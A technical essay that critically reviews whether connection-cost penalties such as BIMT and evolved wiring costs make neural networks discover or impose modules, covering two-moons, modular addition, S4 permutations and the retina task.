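An L1 penalty is the same for all three choices. It does discourage unnecessarily large weights. Weights of 5 and 1 also give a difference of 4, but their penalty is 6, so training will tend to shrink both until they reach 4 and 0. As long as the two weights have opposite signs, or one of them is zero, the L1 penalty is the same however the difference is split between them. A penalty on squared weights is lowest when the split is even.

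The length-weighted penalty is lower for the nearer output, here by a factor of eleven. The difference shrinks as the neuron moves towards the midpoint between the outputs, where both lengths are 0.6 and all three choices have a penalty of 2.4.

This also helps to explain why a symmetric phase came first. The two output probabilities sum to 1, so the errors at the two outputs are equal and opposite. The prediction loss on its own therefore changes a neuron's two outgoing weights by equal amounts in opposite directions. The length-weighted penalty acts more strongly on the longer connection, and as long as the lengths differ, it can keep shifting weight to the shorter one.

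The form of the weight penalty, as well as distance, can produce one-sided connections. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), which extends this kind of training to reinforcement learning, points out that an ordinary L1 penalty is the same for two weights of size x as for one of size 2x. It therefore penalizes log(|w| + 1) instead of |w|. In the example above, the penalty is then about 1.61 for a single weight of 4 and about 2.20 for two weights of size 2, before distance is taken into account. The log penalty is lower when only one output is used, whichever output that is, and distance determines which one.

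This does not explain why every useful neuron ended up feeding the same output. If one neuron sat below each output, the arrangement with the lowest penalty would connect each neuron to its own output, and both outputs would stay in use. The reason may be that both terms of the published formula use the same x₂ neuron. Moving the later neurons close together would shorten their connections to it, and they would then probably be nearer to the same output. Whether this would reduce the penalty enough to explain the result depends on the spacing of the neurons and the sizes of the weights, so this is only a guess.

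The choice of class 1 must come from the random starting weights or the layout, because the two crescents in the data are interchangeable apart from noise. Rotating the plane by half a turn around (0.5, 0.25) moves each crescent exactly onto the other. Over many random starts, the class 2 output should survive about half the time.

The empty output is therefore imposed structure, not discovered structure. It does not affect the predictions, but it shows that a striking feature of a BIMT diagram need not correspond to anything in the task. A single output with a logistic function, which turns one score into a probability, would remove the redundancy.

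### A small network or a modular one?

Liu and colleagues describe the network as becoming "increasingly sparse and modular". The network clearly becomes sparser, but its modularity is doubtful, because a network can be small and sparse without having any modules.

Modularity depends on where the connections are, so a sparse network isn't necessarily modular. Six hidden neurons that all contribute to one score could be a single small group. The best candidates for separate groups are the neurons that receive x₁ and the one that receives x₂. But the first-layer neurons have no connections to one another, and the network has to combine their signals to make its only decision.

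One would also expect pressure towards few connections to separate the inputs in the first layer, since a neuron that receives one input needs one fewer incoming weight than a neuron that receives both. The task contributes to this separation because the boundary between the crescents happens to allow a solution built from single-input neurons. But this is a much weaker finding than two blocks that each produce a correct answer.

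The modularity score can't settle the question, and in any case BIMT raised it only from about 0.29 to 0.34 on this task. Very sparse graphs can score well for reasons that have little to do with modules. Take eight nodes in a single chain, with seven edges, and cut the chain in the middle. Each half has three edges inside it and a total degree of 7, so

Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.357

The two triangles joined by a bridge, which most people would call modular, have exactly this score, but the chain has no natural place to cut.

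Bagrow (2012), in *Communities and bottlenecks*, showed the same for trees, which are connected graphs without loops. Trees have the fewest edges a connected graph can have and aren't usually regarded as modular, yet their scores can come close to the maximum of 1. Even a thin string of neighbours looks unusually well connected compared with the chance baseline. *Modularity of regular and treelike graphs* (2016) cites similar results for plain rings and for lattices, whose scores approach 1 as the graphs grow. If training strips a network down to a few thin branches, its score may therefore rise even when no group has its own function.

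Sparsity can also fail to bring out parts that do exist, even though it divided the independent formulas. Qian and colleagues trained a linear network with 32 hidden neurons to reproduce its four inputs, a task with four independent parts. An L1 penalty produced sparse connections but no modules, while a mixed penalty that they derived from the effects of noise produced modules on the same data. In copying tasks like this one, using separate neurons for each input gives the lowest L1 penalty, so training presumably stopped short of the best solution.

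Liu and colleagues say that understanding the benefits of BIMT will require "careful disentanglement of network sparsity and modularity". On the two-moons task, the evidence supports sparsity. BIMT found a network small enough to write down, which is useful for interpretation, but the experiment does not show that it found modules.

### Two moon problems side by side

A small change would give the task separable parts. The network could receive four inputs, the coordinates of a point (x₁, x₂) from one pair of crescents and a point (x₃, x₄) from another, and classify each point. The experimenter would draw the points independently, so that neither helps to classify the other, and use one output per point to avoid the redundancy described above.

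If BIMT finds the division, the diagram should show two blocks with no connections between them. Ablating the first block should then reduce the first decision to guessing, at about 50% accuracy, and leave the second at or near 100%. Ablating the second block should do the reverse. Ablating a single weight in the original network could never separate the two decisions this way.

The experiment would also need a version of the task in which BIMT should not split the inputs into two blocks. One option is to keep both decisions but replace the inputs with x₁ + x₃, x₁ − x₃, x₂ + x₄ and x₂ − x₄. Each decision then depends on all four inputs, so a network that splits them into two separate blocks cannot solve the task, though a network could still separate the two decisions after its first layer. If BIMT split the inputs anyway and accuracy fell, the penalty would be imposing the division.

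These runs would take little compute. The two-moons notebook is in the project's code repository, *Brain-inspired Modular Training (BIMT)* by KindXiaoming, whose examples usually run in minutes on a single processor.

In a related experiment, *KAN 2.0* applied neuron swapping to networks trained on multitask parity, where each of several outputs indicates whether a small group of input bits contains an odd number of ones. Swapping made the modules easy to see in both ordinary networks and KANs. Swapping changes only the layout, so the division into modules must already have been present in the weights.

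## Modular addition and permutations of four objects

The two-moons task tested BIMT on a single small decision with no clear parts. The next two tasks have parts that mathematicians described long before neural networks existed, but they are not visible in a list of the inputs and outputs.

One task is addition modulo 59. The inputs a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 58, and the network has to predict c, the remainder after dividing a + b by 59. For example, 40 + 30 = 70, so c = 11.

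The other task is to combine two permutations, or reorderings, of four objects. There are 24 permutations, and applying one after another always has the same effect as a single one of the 24. The order can change the result. For example, if we start with 1234, swapping the objects in the first and third positions and then reversing the row gives 4123, but reversing the row before the swap gives 2341.

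Both tasks are based on groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the set. One member leaves every member unchanged when combined with it, each member has an opposite that undoes it, and (x + y) + z always equals x + (y + z). The 24 permutations of four objects form the group called S4.

The networks receive each number or permutation only as a label and learn an embedding for it, a list of 32 values. They pass the embeddings of a and b through two hidden layers to score each possible answer. Liu and colleagues trained on 80% of the possible pairs and tested on the rest. They set λ a hundred times higher than for the formulas. Vanilla training, an L1 penalty and BIMT all reached 100% accuracy on both tasks, so all the modules described below came from networks that still solved their tasks.

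### How addition splits into frequencies

The numbers from 0 to 58 can be spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the wrap-around at 59 is automatic. The order of the numbers depends on the frequency k, which places the number t at the angle 2πkt/59. With frequency 2, for example, consecutive numbers are two steps apart and the sequence goes around the circle twice. Frequencies k and 59 − k give mirror images of the same circle, so there are 29 different circles.

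With any one of these circles, a network can give each candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

This equals 1 for the correct answer and less for every other candidate. Because 59 is prime, each frequency puts the 59 numbers at 59 different points, so a single frequency is enough in principle.

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.994, so a small error in the network could put one of them ahead. If the network adds the scores from frequencies 1 and 8, the correct answer gets 2 and the best wrong answers, 7 places away on either side, get 1.68, which widens the lead from 0.006 to 0.32. Each frequency can therefore solve the task on its own, but only by a small margin, and adding several makes the network more reliable.

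When the modulus is a product of smaller numbers, addition can also split into separate sums. For example, 11 + 8 equals 4 modulo 15. Dividing 11 and 8 by 3 leaves 2 and 2, which add up to 4, or 1 modulo 3. Dividing them by 5 leaves 1 and 3, which add up to 4. The only number below 15 that leaves 1 after division by 3 and 4 after division by 5 is 4. Neither sum depends on the other, so the task becomes separable once each number is written as a pair of remainders. Addition modulo 59 cannot be split this way because 59 is prime.

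Even where this split exists, training may not favour it. The modulus 15 has seven circles: one depends only on remainders modulo 3, two only on remainders modulo 5, and four on both. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on addition modulo 15, without a penalty on connections. Each neuron settled on a single frequency, and the neurons spread almost evenly over all seven circles.

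### How permutations split into representations

The equivalent of a frequency for S4 is an irreducible representation. A representation assigns a square matrix, or grid of numbers, to every member of a group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined member. It is irreducible if it does not break down into smaller representations. The rotations of one circle form a representation of addition modulo 59, and each circle gives a different one. S4 has five irreducible representations:

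| Dimension | Entries in the matrix | What it records | Permutations it can tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Nothing (always 1) | None |
| 1 | 1 | Whether the permutation is even or odd | 2 classes of 12 |
| 2 | 4 | How it rearranges the three ways of splitting four objects into pairs | 6 classes of 4 |
| 3 | 9 | How it moves a tetrahedron whose corners are the four objects | All 24 |
| 3 | 9 | The same, with every sign reversed for odd permutations | All 24 |

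A permutation is even if it takes an even number of swaps to produce, and odd otherwise. Combining two permutations gives an even one if both are even or both are odd, and an odd one otherwise, so a network can tell whether the answer is even or odd from whether each input is even or odd. This is a sub-task with its own correct answer, although solving it only narrows the 24 possible answers to 12.

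Either three-dimensional representation is enough to solve the whole task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes how a network can do this. The network converts each input into its matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and scores each candidate answer by how well its matrix matches the product. If the network uses several representations, their scores all peak at the correct answer and add up there, as the scores from different frequencies do in modular addition.

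The representations in the table have 24 matrix entries in total, the same as the number of permutations. In every finite group, this total equals the number of elements, so any list of 24 values, one for each permutation, is a weighted sum of these entries. An embedding neuron for S4 is such a list, so some mixture of representations will fit it whatever the network has learned. A mixture is therefore evidence of structure only when each neuron uses just one or two representations.

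### Three modules for addition

BIMT produced a tree-like network for addition, with three roots that Liu and colleagues call A, B and C. Each root is a small set of active embedding neurons. When plotted for all 59 numbers, the values of these neurons form a circle for A, another circle for B and a three-dimensional bow tie for C.

Earlier researchers had to rotate the embedding to find such circles, because a circle can lie at any angle in a 32-dimensional space. In the BIMT network, the circles lined up with individual neurons. Liu and colleagues think this is probably because the penalty also applied to the embedding. That would fit the copying example, where an L1 penalty favoured separate neurons over mixed ones.

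The bow tie is harder to explain. If a module has only one frequency, every neuron's values are a mixture of the same cosine and sine, so any plot of them lies in a plane. If the bow tie needs three dimensions, module C contains at least two frequencies, and the borders between the modules do not exactly match the division into frequencies.

Liu and colleagues then removed one module at a time:

| Module removed | Accuracy |
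|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A | 15.25% |
| B | 29.33% |
| C | 33.67% |

Guessing would give about 1.7%. They conclude that the modules cooperate in a way "similar to majority voting for error correction".

The size of the drops is evidence against a literal majority vote. If each module chose one answer and the majority won, at least two of the three would have to be right on every pair for the network to reach 100% accuracy. After the removal of any one module, at least one of the other two would still be right, so accuracy would be at least 50% even if a coin toss settled every disagreement. The measured accuracy is far below 50% whichever module is removed.

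Theorists use "majority voting" loosely to mean adding up scores, which is a better description. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes each neuron as contributing a biased score that depends on its frequency and phase (its starting angle). The biases cancel when the network adds up enough different neurons. The paper also gives the scores that remain in an idealized, very wide network whose neurons square their inputs. The correct answer receives the highest score, but 2a and 2b receive extra scores half as large. For 10 + 20, the main peak is at 30, with false peaks at 20 and 40.

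Residual errors of this kind could explain the drops. If the three modules supplied error-free cosine scores, any two of them would still rank the correct answer first, so accuracy would stay at 100%. The modules must therefore either carry errors that the others cancel or feed later neurons that only work properly when they receive all three signals.

The task does not require this dependence. Ding, Guo and colleagues (*Survival of the Fittest Representation*, 2024) trained networks on addition modulo 59 with ordinary weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, and no penalty for distance. Usually three to five circles survived. A trained network failed when they kept only one of its circles, still had considerable loss with two, and had a loss close to zero with three. But when they started training with only the two circles that had come out strongest in an earlier run, the network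 reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷ with those two alone. Starting with two random circles did not work as well, and other circles returned during training until there were at least three.

Liu and colleagues also argue for voting from the fact that most of their networks had an odd number of modules. An odd number avoids ties between voters, but sums of graded scores almost never tie, so an even number would work just as well. One of Ding and colleagues' trained networks had four circles.

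The wrong answers would be more informative than accuracy, which also can't show what each module contributes. If A and B carried frequencies 1 and 8, for example, most mistakes after removing C should be 7 too high or 7 too low. A different pattern of mistakes for each missing module would show that each has a distinct job, as a functional module must.

### Nine neurons for permutations

For S4, BIMT left nine of the 32 embedding neurons active. Liu and colleagues write that this agrees exactly with the theory of Chughtai and colleagues, because S4 has a representation by 3 × 3 matrices, which have nine entries.

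The nine neurons do not correspond to the nine entries of the 3 × 3 matrices, because one neuron has the value 1 for every even permutation and −1 for every odd one. This neuron carries the even-or-odd representation, which is uncorrelated with every matrix entry, so no weighted sum of the entries can reproduce it. That leaves at most eight neurons to carry the nine entries.

Liu and colleagues report similar evidence in an appendix. They searched for the best linear conversion from the tetrahedron matrices to the learned embedding, and measured the fraction of the embedding's total squared size that it failed to reproduce. The search gave an error of 0.56 for all 100 random seeds, whereas a perfect match would give 0.

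The agreement between seeds shows that the search worked, but it does not establish whether another trained network would give 0.56. All 100 searches appear to have used the same trained embedding, and because the conversion could be any 9 × 9 matrix, the problem amounts to an ordinary linear regression with one best value.

Every list of 24 values is a weighted sum of entries from the five representations, so whatever the tetrahedron representation cannot reproduce must come from the other four. This is a simpler explanation of the error than the non-linearity Liu and colleagues infer from it. The even-or-odd neuron accounts for some of the error, and the other three-dimensional representation, which the fit left out, could account for much of the rest.

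This is compatible with their own conjecture that the network combined several representations because the result was sparser than any one of them. Their measure estimates how many of the 216 embedding values (nine neurons times 24 permutations) effectively matter. The learned embedding scored about 80, while three versions of the tetrahedron representation scored between 108 and 153. If the conjecture is right, S4 determined which representations were available, and the penalty influenced how the network combined them.

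### Representations or cosets?

Apart from the even-or-odd neuron, the active neurons had values close to 1, −1 or 0. Liu and colleagues link these neurons to subgroups and cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the larger one, such as the six permutations that leave object 4 in last place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset, such as the six permutations that put object 4 in first place.

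In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) based their whole explanation on cosets. They repeated the set-up of Chughtai and colleagues for permutations of five and six objects and found that almost every neuron took a nearly constant value on each coset of some subgroup. In their account, the signals from the two inputs cancel when the combined permutation belongs to a particular coset, and the network identifies the answer from many such tests. Chughtai and colleagues had explained the same kind of network in terms of matrix multiplication.

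The two teams disagree about how networks combine the parts, but both take the parts from the group, so their disagreement matters less than it might seem for the question of where modules come from. Both descriptions also fit a neuron that tracks one of the 16 facts of the form "object i is in position j" for four objects. Each fact holds for exactly the permutations in one coset, and it is also a weighted sum of a constant and the nine entries of the tetrahedron representation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, later worked towards a single account.

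Both teams also found the even-or-odd part in networks trained without a penalty on connection length. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two neurons devoted to it. In the network for five objects that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, 7 neurons carried only this representation, 119 carried only a four-dimensional one, and the remaining 2 were always off.

This is the best evidence that networks learn the division into representations on their own. The penalty in that network was weight decay, which does little to remove connections, yet the active neurons still divided cleanly by representation. Ordinary training also produces neurons like the one BIMT found for S4.

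However, this part may contribute little to the network's answers, even though it is easy to recognize. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the even-or-odd information about the answer from the hidden layer, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 0.0009, which is still very small. Removing the four-dimensional information raised the loss to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

### Changing the seed and the starting noise

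Liu and colleagues tested how stable the addition modules were by fixing a random seed and adding noise to the network's initial parameters. Noise with a standard deviation of only 10⁻⁶ noticeably changed the network between the second layer and the output, although most of the modules stayed in the same positions. They conjecture that training passes through many branching points, where a tiny change can lead to a different solution.

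Swapping may add to the sensitivity, because a tiny difference in cost can change which swap the algorithm makes. Repeating the noise test with swapping turned off would show how much swapping contributes.

Different seeds changed the layout more, including the number and arrangement of the modules. The networks still kept a tree-like shape, and many contained repeated copies of one small pattern in which three first-layer neurons feed one second-layer neuron.

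Some of this variation is unavoidable, because nothing in addition modulo 59 favors one frequency over another. Doubling every number modulo 59 turns each correct sum into another correct sum, and turns the circle for frequency 1 into the circle for frequency 2. Multiplying by other numbers can turn any of these circles into any other. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that any choice of non-zero frequencies can solve addition modulo an odd prime, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of hidden neurons grows. The frequencies a network uses must therefore depend on its starting values, the choice of training examples or the training process.

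Ding and colleagues traced much of the selection to the starting values. The stronger a frequency was in the initial embedding, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. They also changed the strength of one frequency before training. It survived almost every time when they made it much stronger than the rest, and rarely when they made it much weaker.

The representations of a permutation group differ in size, which can make networks more likely to learn some than others, but training also affects which ones they learn. Over 50 seeds on permutations of five objects, Chughtai and colleagues found that networks most often learned the even-or-odd representation and one of the four-dimensional ones, and never the six-dimensional one. In the set-up that He and colleagues used for permutations of four objects, networks learned larger representations more often because random starting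 weights contain more of them.

### How many parts a network uses

The group does not determine the number of parts either. Ding and colleagues found that more circles survived when the embedding was larger and fewer when weight decay was stronger. With no weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalize to new pairs.

A network can also spread the same method over very different numbers of neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 and checked that they all used frequencies in the same way. Under a standard training rule, the method effectively occupied 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When they gave every neuron a learning signal of equal size, it occupied 254, and test accuracy was about two percentage points lower. The spread-out networks were more robust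 to random deletion of neurons but harder to prune.

BIMT's penalty strongly favors compact networks, which may partly explain the steep drops after removing a module. Because the penalty applies to every connection, training tends to leave few spare ones. If so, the drops reflect the training method as much as they reflect addition.

These results help answer whether the changes between runs are superficial or fundamental, which Liu and colleagues leave open. For addition, a change is superficial if moving neurons within their layers, or multiplying all the numbers by a constant modulo 59, would turn one network into the other. Differences in position and some differences in frequency are superficial in this sense, but a change from three modules to five is not, because neither operation changes how many frequencies a network uses.

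The frequencies and representations also appear without the penalty, but the penalty seems to make them easier to see by lining them up with individual neurons and removing the connections around them. A plain L1 penalty raised the modularity score on both tasks, and BIMT raised it further. The group has no spatial layout, so the modules' positions come entirely from training.

A modulus of 57 would be a useful comparison with 59 because it is almost the same size but equals 3 × 19, so the task splits into a sum modulo 3 and a sum modulo 19. If BIMT found this division, removing the module for the sum modulo 3 should reduce accuracy to about one in three, and removing the other should reduce it to about one in nineteen. The results for 15 suggest that unpenalized training would not produce these two modules, so if BIMT did, the penalty would be responsible. If BIMT instead produced the same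 kind of tree for 57 as for 59, its modules would not match the task's clearest division.

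## The retina task and a version that cannot be split

Unlike the tasks so far, the task in the experiment on which BIMT's idea rests came with a matched version that has no separable parts. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) wanted to explain why brains and many other biological networks are modular. They proposed that natural selection favours networks with fewer and shorter connections, because connections take resources to build and maintain, and that modules are a by-product. Nobody can make connections free of these demands in a living species, so they evolved small artificial networks on a computer.

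### Recognizing objects on both halves

The network has eight inputs, which represent the pixels of a tiny retina, four on the left and four on the right. Each half can show 16 patterns, eight of which count as objects. The objects differ slightly between the two halves. The network should answer yes only if both halves show an object, which is true of 8 × 8 = 64 of the 256 possible images.

This task is separable until its last step. The output depends only on whether the left half shows an object and whether the right half does. A single neuron can then combine these two results.

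An evolutionary algorithm searched for networks that solve the task. It started with a population of random networks, copied the better ones more often, and made small random changes (mutations) to the copies. A mutation could add or remove a connection, or change a weight or bias by one step. In one condition, selection depended only on the share of images that a network classified correctly. In the other, selection also favored a low connection cost, but only 25% of the time, so accuracy mattered more. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

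The connection cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Clune and colleagues fixed the positions of the inputs and outputs, and calculated the cost with the hidden neurons placed wherever they made the sum smallest. They also tried a simpler cost, the number of connections.

| Cost | Median Q | Left and right inputs in separate modules | One neuron solves each half |
|---|---|---|---|
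| None | 0.18 | 0% | 0% |
| Squared length | 0.42 | 56% | 39% |
| Number of connections | 0.36 | 52% | 10% |

Two unconnected halves would score 0.5, but here both halves have to feed the same output, so 0.42 is close to the score of a clean two-way split.

The figures for separate modules come from dividing each network into the two groups that give the highest Q and checking whether the left and right inputs fall into different groups. Two random groups of four inputs would match the halves of the retina once in 35 times, so 56% is far above chance. The last column is better evidence of functional modules. It counts networks in which one neuron gives the correct answer for the left half of every image and another does so for the right half.

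The cost also made the networks more accurate. The median network evolved with it classified all 256 images correctly, while the median network evolved without it got about five wrong.

Clune and colleagues then took perfect networks from both conditions and changed the task to detecting whether *either* half showed an object. Networks evolved with the cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for networks evolved without it. When the tasks were switched in the opposite order, the medians were 12 and 222.5 generations. A network with a separate detector for each half only needs to change how it combines their outputs, so the faster adaptation fits the other signs of functional modules. But networks evolved with the cost also have fewer connections to adjust, which could account for some of the difference.

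In 44% of the runs with a connection cost in *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, the best division of the network did not separate the left inputs from the right ones. Modules also formed without a cost when the question kept alternating between "both halves" and "either half", a result from earlier research that Clune and colleagues reproduced. Alternating questions reward networks that keep the two detectors intact, so they favor the task's division more directly than a connection cost does. These results are less clear-cut than Clune's account in the paper's press materials, where he says that modules appear immediately once connections have a cost and that "without a cost, modules never form".

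### Exclusive-or problems

The retina task has one output, so a network must eventually combine the results from the two halves. Clune and colleagues also evolved networks on two problems that they describe as fully separable. Both use the exclusive-or function (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The first problem has ten inputs and five outputs, and each output is the XOR of its own pair of inputs. The second has eight inputs and two outputs, and some of its XORs take the results of other XORs as inputs.

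Networks formed separate modules for the parts in nearly every run with a connection cost, and almost never without one. The cost produced the expected modules much more reliably here than on the retina task, where the parts share an output. One would expect this dependence on the task if the networks discover the modules.

The layout may have helped, though. In the five-part problem, the experimenters placed each output directly above the midpoint of its two inputs, so the shortest connections were also the correct ones.

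### Shuffled inputs and other controls

The original retina layout has the same weakness. The eight inputs are in a row with the left pixels on the left, so a preference for short connections would tend to divide the network down the middle regardless of the task.

Clune and colleagues therefore placed the inputs in a random order at the start of each run. Median Q was 0.35, not significantly different from the 0.42 with the original order, and the median network still performed perfectly. Many of the evolved modules still handled the left and right halves separately, although the pixels of the two halves were now mixed along the row. Clune and colleagues show this in drawings and give no percentage. This separation is good evidence that the task determined the borders between modules.

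Penalizing the number of connections is a similar control, because it ignores layout. It separated the left and right inputs almost as often as penalizing connection length did (52% against 56%), and the difference in Q was not significant. As with the L1 penalty on the formulas, most of the separation seems to come from having fewer connections, not shorter ones.

But only 10% of the networks in this condition had one neuron for each half of the task, compared with 39% under the length penalty. Clune and colleagues call this difference minor. It matters more for deciding whether modules are functional, because two networks can have similar scores and similar borders while only one calculates the answers to the two sub-questions.

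Two more controls rule out simpler explanations. Selecting for a random number alongside accuracy did not have the same effect, so the modules don't come from just having a second goal. Mutations that removed connections ten times as often as they added them did not produce modular networks either. The networks became modular only when selection favoured those with less wiring.

### Counting four pixels

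Clune and colleagues made a version that cannot be split by keeping the eight pixels and asking whether any four of them were on. They call this problem non-modular because it requires information from all the inputs. Networks evolved with a connection cost were still more modular than those evolved without one, though less modular than on the original task.

The article's text gives these results as p-values, with the scores themselves in a chart. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the condition had no effect. The test used here ranks all the networks by Q, so its p-value depends on how often a network from one condition outranks a network from the other. Assuming 50 runs per condition, as in the main experiment, one can work backwards from the p-value to that frequency:

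| Comparison | p-value | Share of pairs in which the first network has the higher Q |
|---|---|---|
| Four-pixel task: cost against no cost | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | Practically 100% |
| Original task: cost against no cost | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | About 83% |
| With the cost: original task against four-pixel task | 0.0011 | About 69% |

If a condition had no effect, the share would be 50%. On the four-pixel task, practically every network evolved with the cost was more modular than every network evolved without it. The cost raised modularity more consistently here than on the task with a real division, though not necessarily by a larger amount.

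The first row supports the view that modules are imposed, since the connection cost raised Q even though the task has no left and right sub-questions. The third row supports the view that they are discovered, since the same cost produced more modularity when the task had those sub-questions. Taken at face value, the control suggests that a connection cost always adds some modularity and that a separable task adds more.

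There are two problems with taking it at face value. The first is that a high Q on this task need not involve anything that most people would call a module. If "any four" means at least four, a single neuron could in principle do the whole job by adding up the pixels and checking the total. The networks had three hidden layers, so this solution needs eight connections into the counting neuron and three more to relay its answer to the output. Grouping the inputs with the counting neuron, and the remaining three neurons together, gives

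Q = 10/11 − (17/22)² − (5/22)² ≈ 0.26

That is well above the 0.18 that networks reached on the original task without a connection penalty, even though this network keeps none of its inputs separate. Like the chain and the trees discussed for two moons, it scores well because it is sparse.

The second problem is that the four-pixel task is not completely entangled. A network could count the lit pixels in each half separately and then combine the counts. Each half would have to pass on one of five counts, from 0 to 4, whereas in the original task it only has to pass on whether it contains an object. Some of the modularity on the four-pixel task could still reflect a division in the task itself.

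Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen (2019), in *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives*, used a stricter version of the task. They randomly chose 64 of the 256 images to require a yes, the same share as in the original task. With almost any such choice, each of the 16 left-hand patterns affects the answer differently, so summarizing either half's pixels loses information needed for the answer.

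Their networks had no connection cost. In one condition, selection directly favoured both high Q and accuracy. On the random version, these networks performed worse than networks selected for accuracy alone, as one would expect when modules are imposed on a task that cannot be split.

Selecting for Q did not reliably find the right modules on the original task either. It produced the most modular networks of any condition, but only 22% of them matched the left-right division. With the connection cost used by Clune and colleagues, 56% did, although the two experiments differ in other ways, including how often the second goal affected selection. Minimizing connection cost may work better because a connection between the two detectors adds to the cost and does nothing useful, whereas many different groupings can give a high Q.

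Training with a connection cost on the random version would be a better test than the four-pixel task. If Q still rose without a loss of accuracy, the task's division could not explain the rise.

### Networks that solve nothing

The most direct evidence that a cost can raise modularity by itself comes from random networks with no task. Clune and colleagues generated such networks and found that those with lower costs tended to be more modular. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) repeated this on a larger scale, generating 20,000 networks for each possible number of connections and requiring only that every input had some path to the output. Again, the low-cost networks tended to have high Q.

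No task shaped these networks, so this part of the effect can't come from a task's structure. Selecting for networks with less wiring usually raises Q.

Selecting for accuracy does little to counteract this. When Clune and colleagues searched for the most accurate network at each combination of connection cost and modularity, they found perfect networks for the retina task throughout the range, including many with high connection costs and low modularity. Among perfect networks below a certain connection cost, those with lower costs were more modular. Including connection cost in the selection criteria favors these low-cost networks, while selecting for accuracy alone does not.

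However, Mengistu and colleagues also found an effect of connection costs that does not depend on Q. Their main task combines eight inputs in stages, applying AND to neighbouring pairs, XOR to pairs of the results, and AND to the two remaining values. Networks evolved without a connection cost tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer. Those evolved with the cost more often had neurons that gave the correct answer to the intermediate steps.

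In another condition, selection favoured accuracy, low connection cost and *low* modularity. The resulting networks had no higher Q than networks evolved for accuracy alone, but they solved significantly more of the intermediate steps. A connection cost can therefore lead networks to find the parts of a task even when their wiring has no visible modules. This supports discovery and is a reason to examine what individual neurons calculate as well as how they connect.

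### Earlier studies of what and where

The idea that short connections lead to modules predates the retina experiment. In *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, Jacobs and Jordan (1992) found that networks that learn with a preference for short connections tend to divide tasks into subtasks. They drew a distinction much like the one between discovered and imposed modules. Their previous method was meant to let a network "discover the modular structure that is present in the environment", whereas the modules in the 1992 study came from a bias in the learner.

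Jacobs and Jordan used a task in which a network receives an image of one of nine shapes in one of nine positions on a 5 × 5 pixel grid. Nine outputs identify the shape (what) and nine identify its position (where). Both answers require the whole image, so the inputs can't be divided between them. But every shape appears in every position, so neither answer gives information about the other, and separate groups of hidden neurons can calculate them.

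Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi (2000), in *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*, objected that Jacobs and Jordan's network formed separate modules for the two answers because they had fixed the neurons' positions in a way that favoured this division. The objection is weaker for the retina experiment, where shuffling the inputs made little difference, and for BIMT, which can rearrange the neurons during training.

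Layout did matter in some later simulations of the same task. Bullinaria reports in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* that one series of networks showed no sign of modules until the experimenters limited the length of connections and placed the outputs for the two answers far enough apart. The task was the same throughout, so its separability alone was not enough to produce modules.

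The error measure a network minimizes can also affect whether modules evolve, even without any preference for short connections. In *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, Bullinaria (2001) used simulated evolution to set how many of 18 hidden neurons served each answer or both, while each network learned its weights by gradient descent. When the networks minimized squared error, evolution soon removed nearly all the shared neurons. When they minimized cross-entropy, evolution favoured networks whose two answers shared their hidden neurons, and these networks learned better than the modular ones.

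With 36 hidden neurons, the cross-entropy result stayed the same, but squared error produced modules in some runs but not others. Even a different random seed could change the outcome.

These experiments had no connection cost, so they don't contradict the finding that such a cost produces modules. They do show that a separable task doesn't always favour a modular network. They are also relevant to comparisons between the BIMT tasks. Liu and colleagues trained on squared error for the formulas and on cross-entropy for two moons, so a difference in modularity between those tasks could partly reflect the choice of loss.

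### From evolution to gradient descent

The retina networks differ from BIMT networks in ways that limit how far the results apply to BIMT. They had at most 23 neurons, including the inputs, and their weights could only be −2, −1, 1 or 2. A connection was either present or absent, and its penalty did not depend on its weight. BIMT penalizes each connection by its length times its absolute weight, so training can reduce the penalty gradually and leave weak connections behind. Clune and colleagues got qualitatively similar results with continuous weights, but those networks still changed through random mutation.

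Gradient descent could hardly have trained the original networks. Each neuron multiplied its summed input by 20 before applying tanh, so its output jumped almost directly from −1 to 1 and was nearly flat everywhere else. Where the output is flat, a small change in a weight has almost no effect on the error, so the gradient is close to zero.

The retina experiment also penalized long connections more heavily, relative to short ones, than BIMT does. It squared the lengths, so one connection of length 2 was penalized as much as four of length 1. Under BIMT, it is penalized as much as two, if the weights are equal. The retina experiment also assumed the best possible positions for the hidden neurons, whereas BIMT searches for good positions by swapping neurons.

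Evolution and gradient descent can succeed on different problems, too. When Di Ferdinando and colleagues evolved both the architecture and the weights for the what-and-where task, the total error was still about 40 after 10,000 generations. When evolution chose only the architecture and each network learned its weights by gradient descent, the error fell to 1.6. Evolution alone tended to assign too many neurons to the easier "where" question and could not move them to the harder "what" question later.

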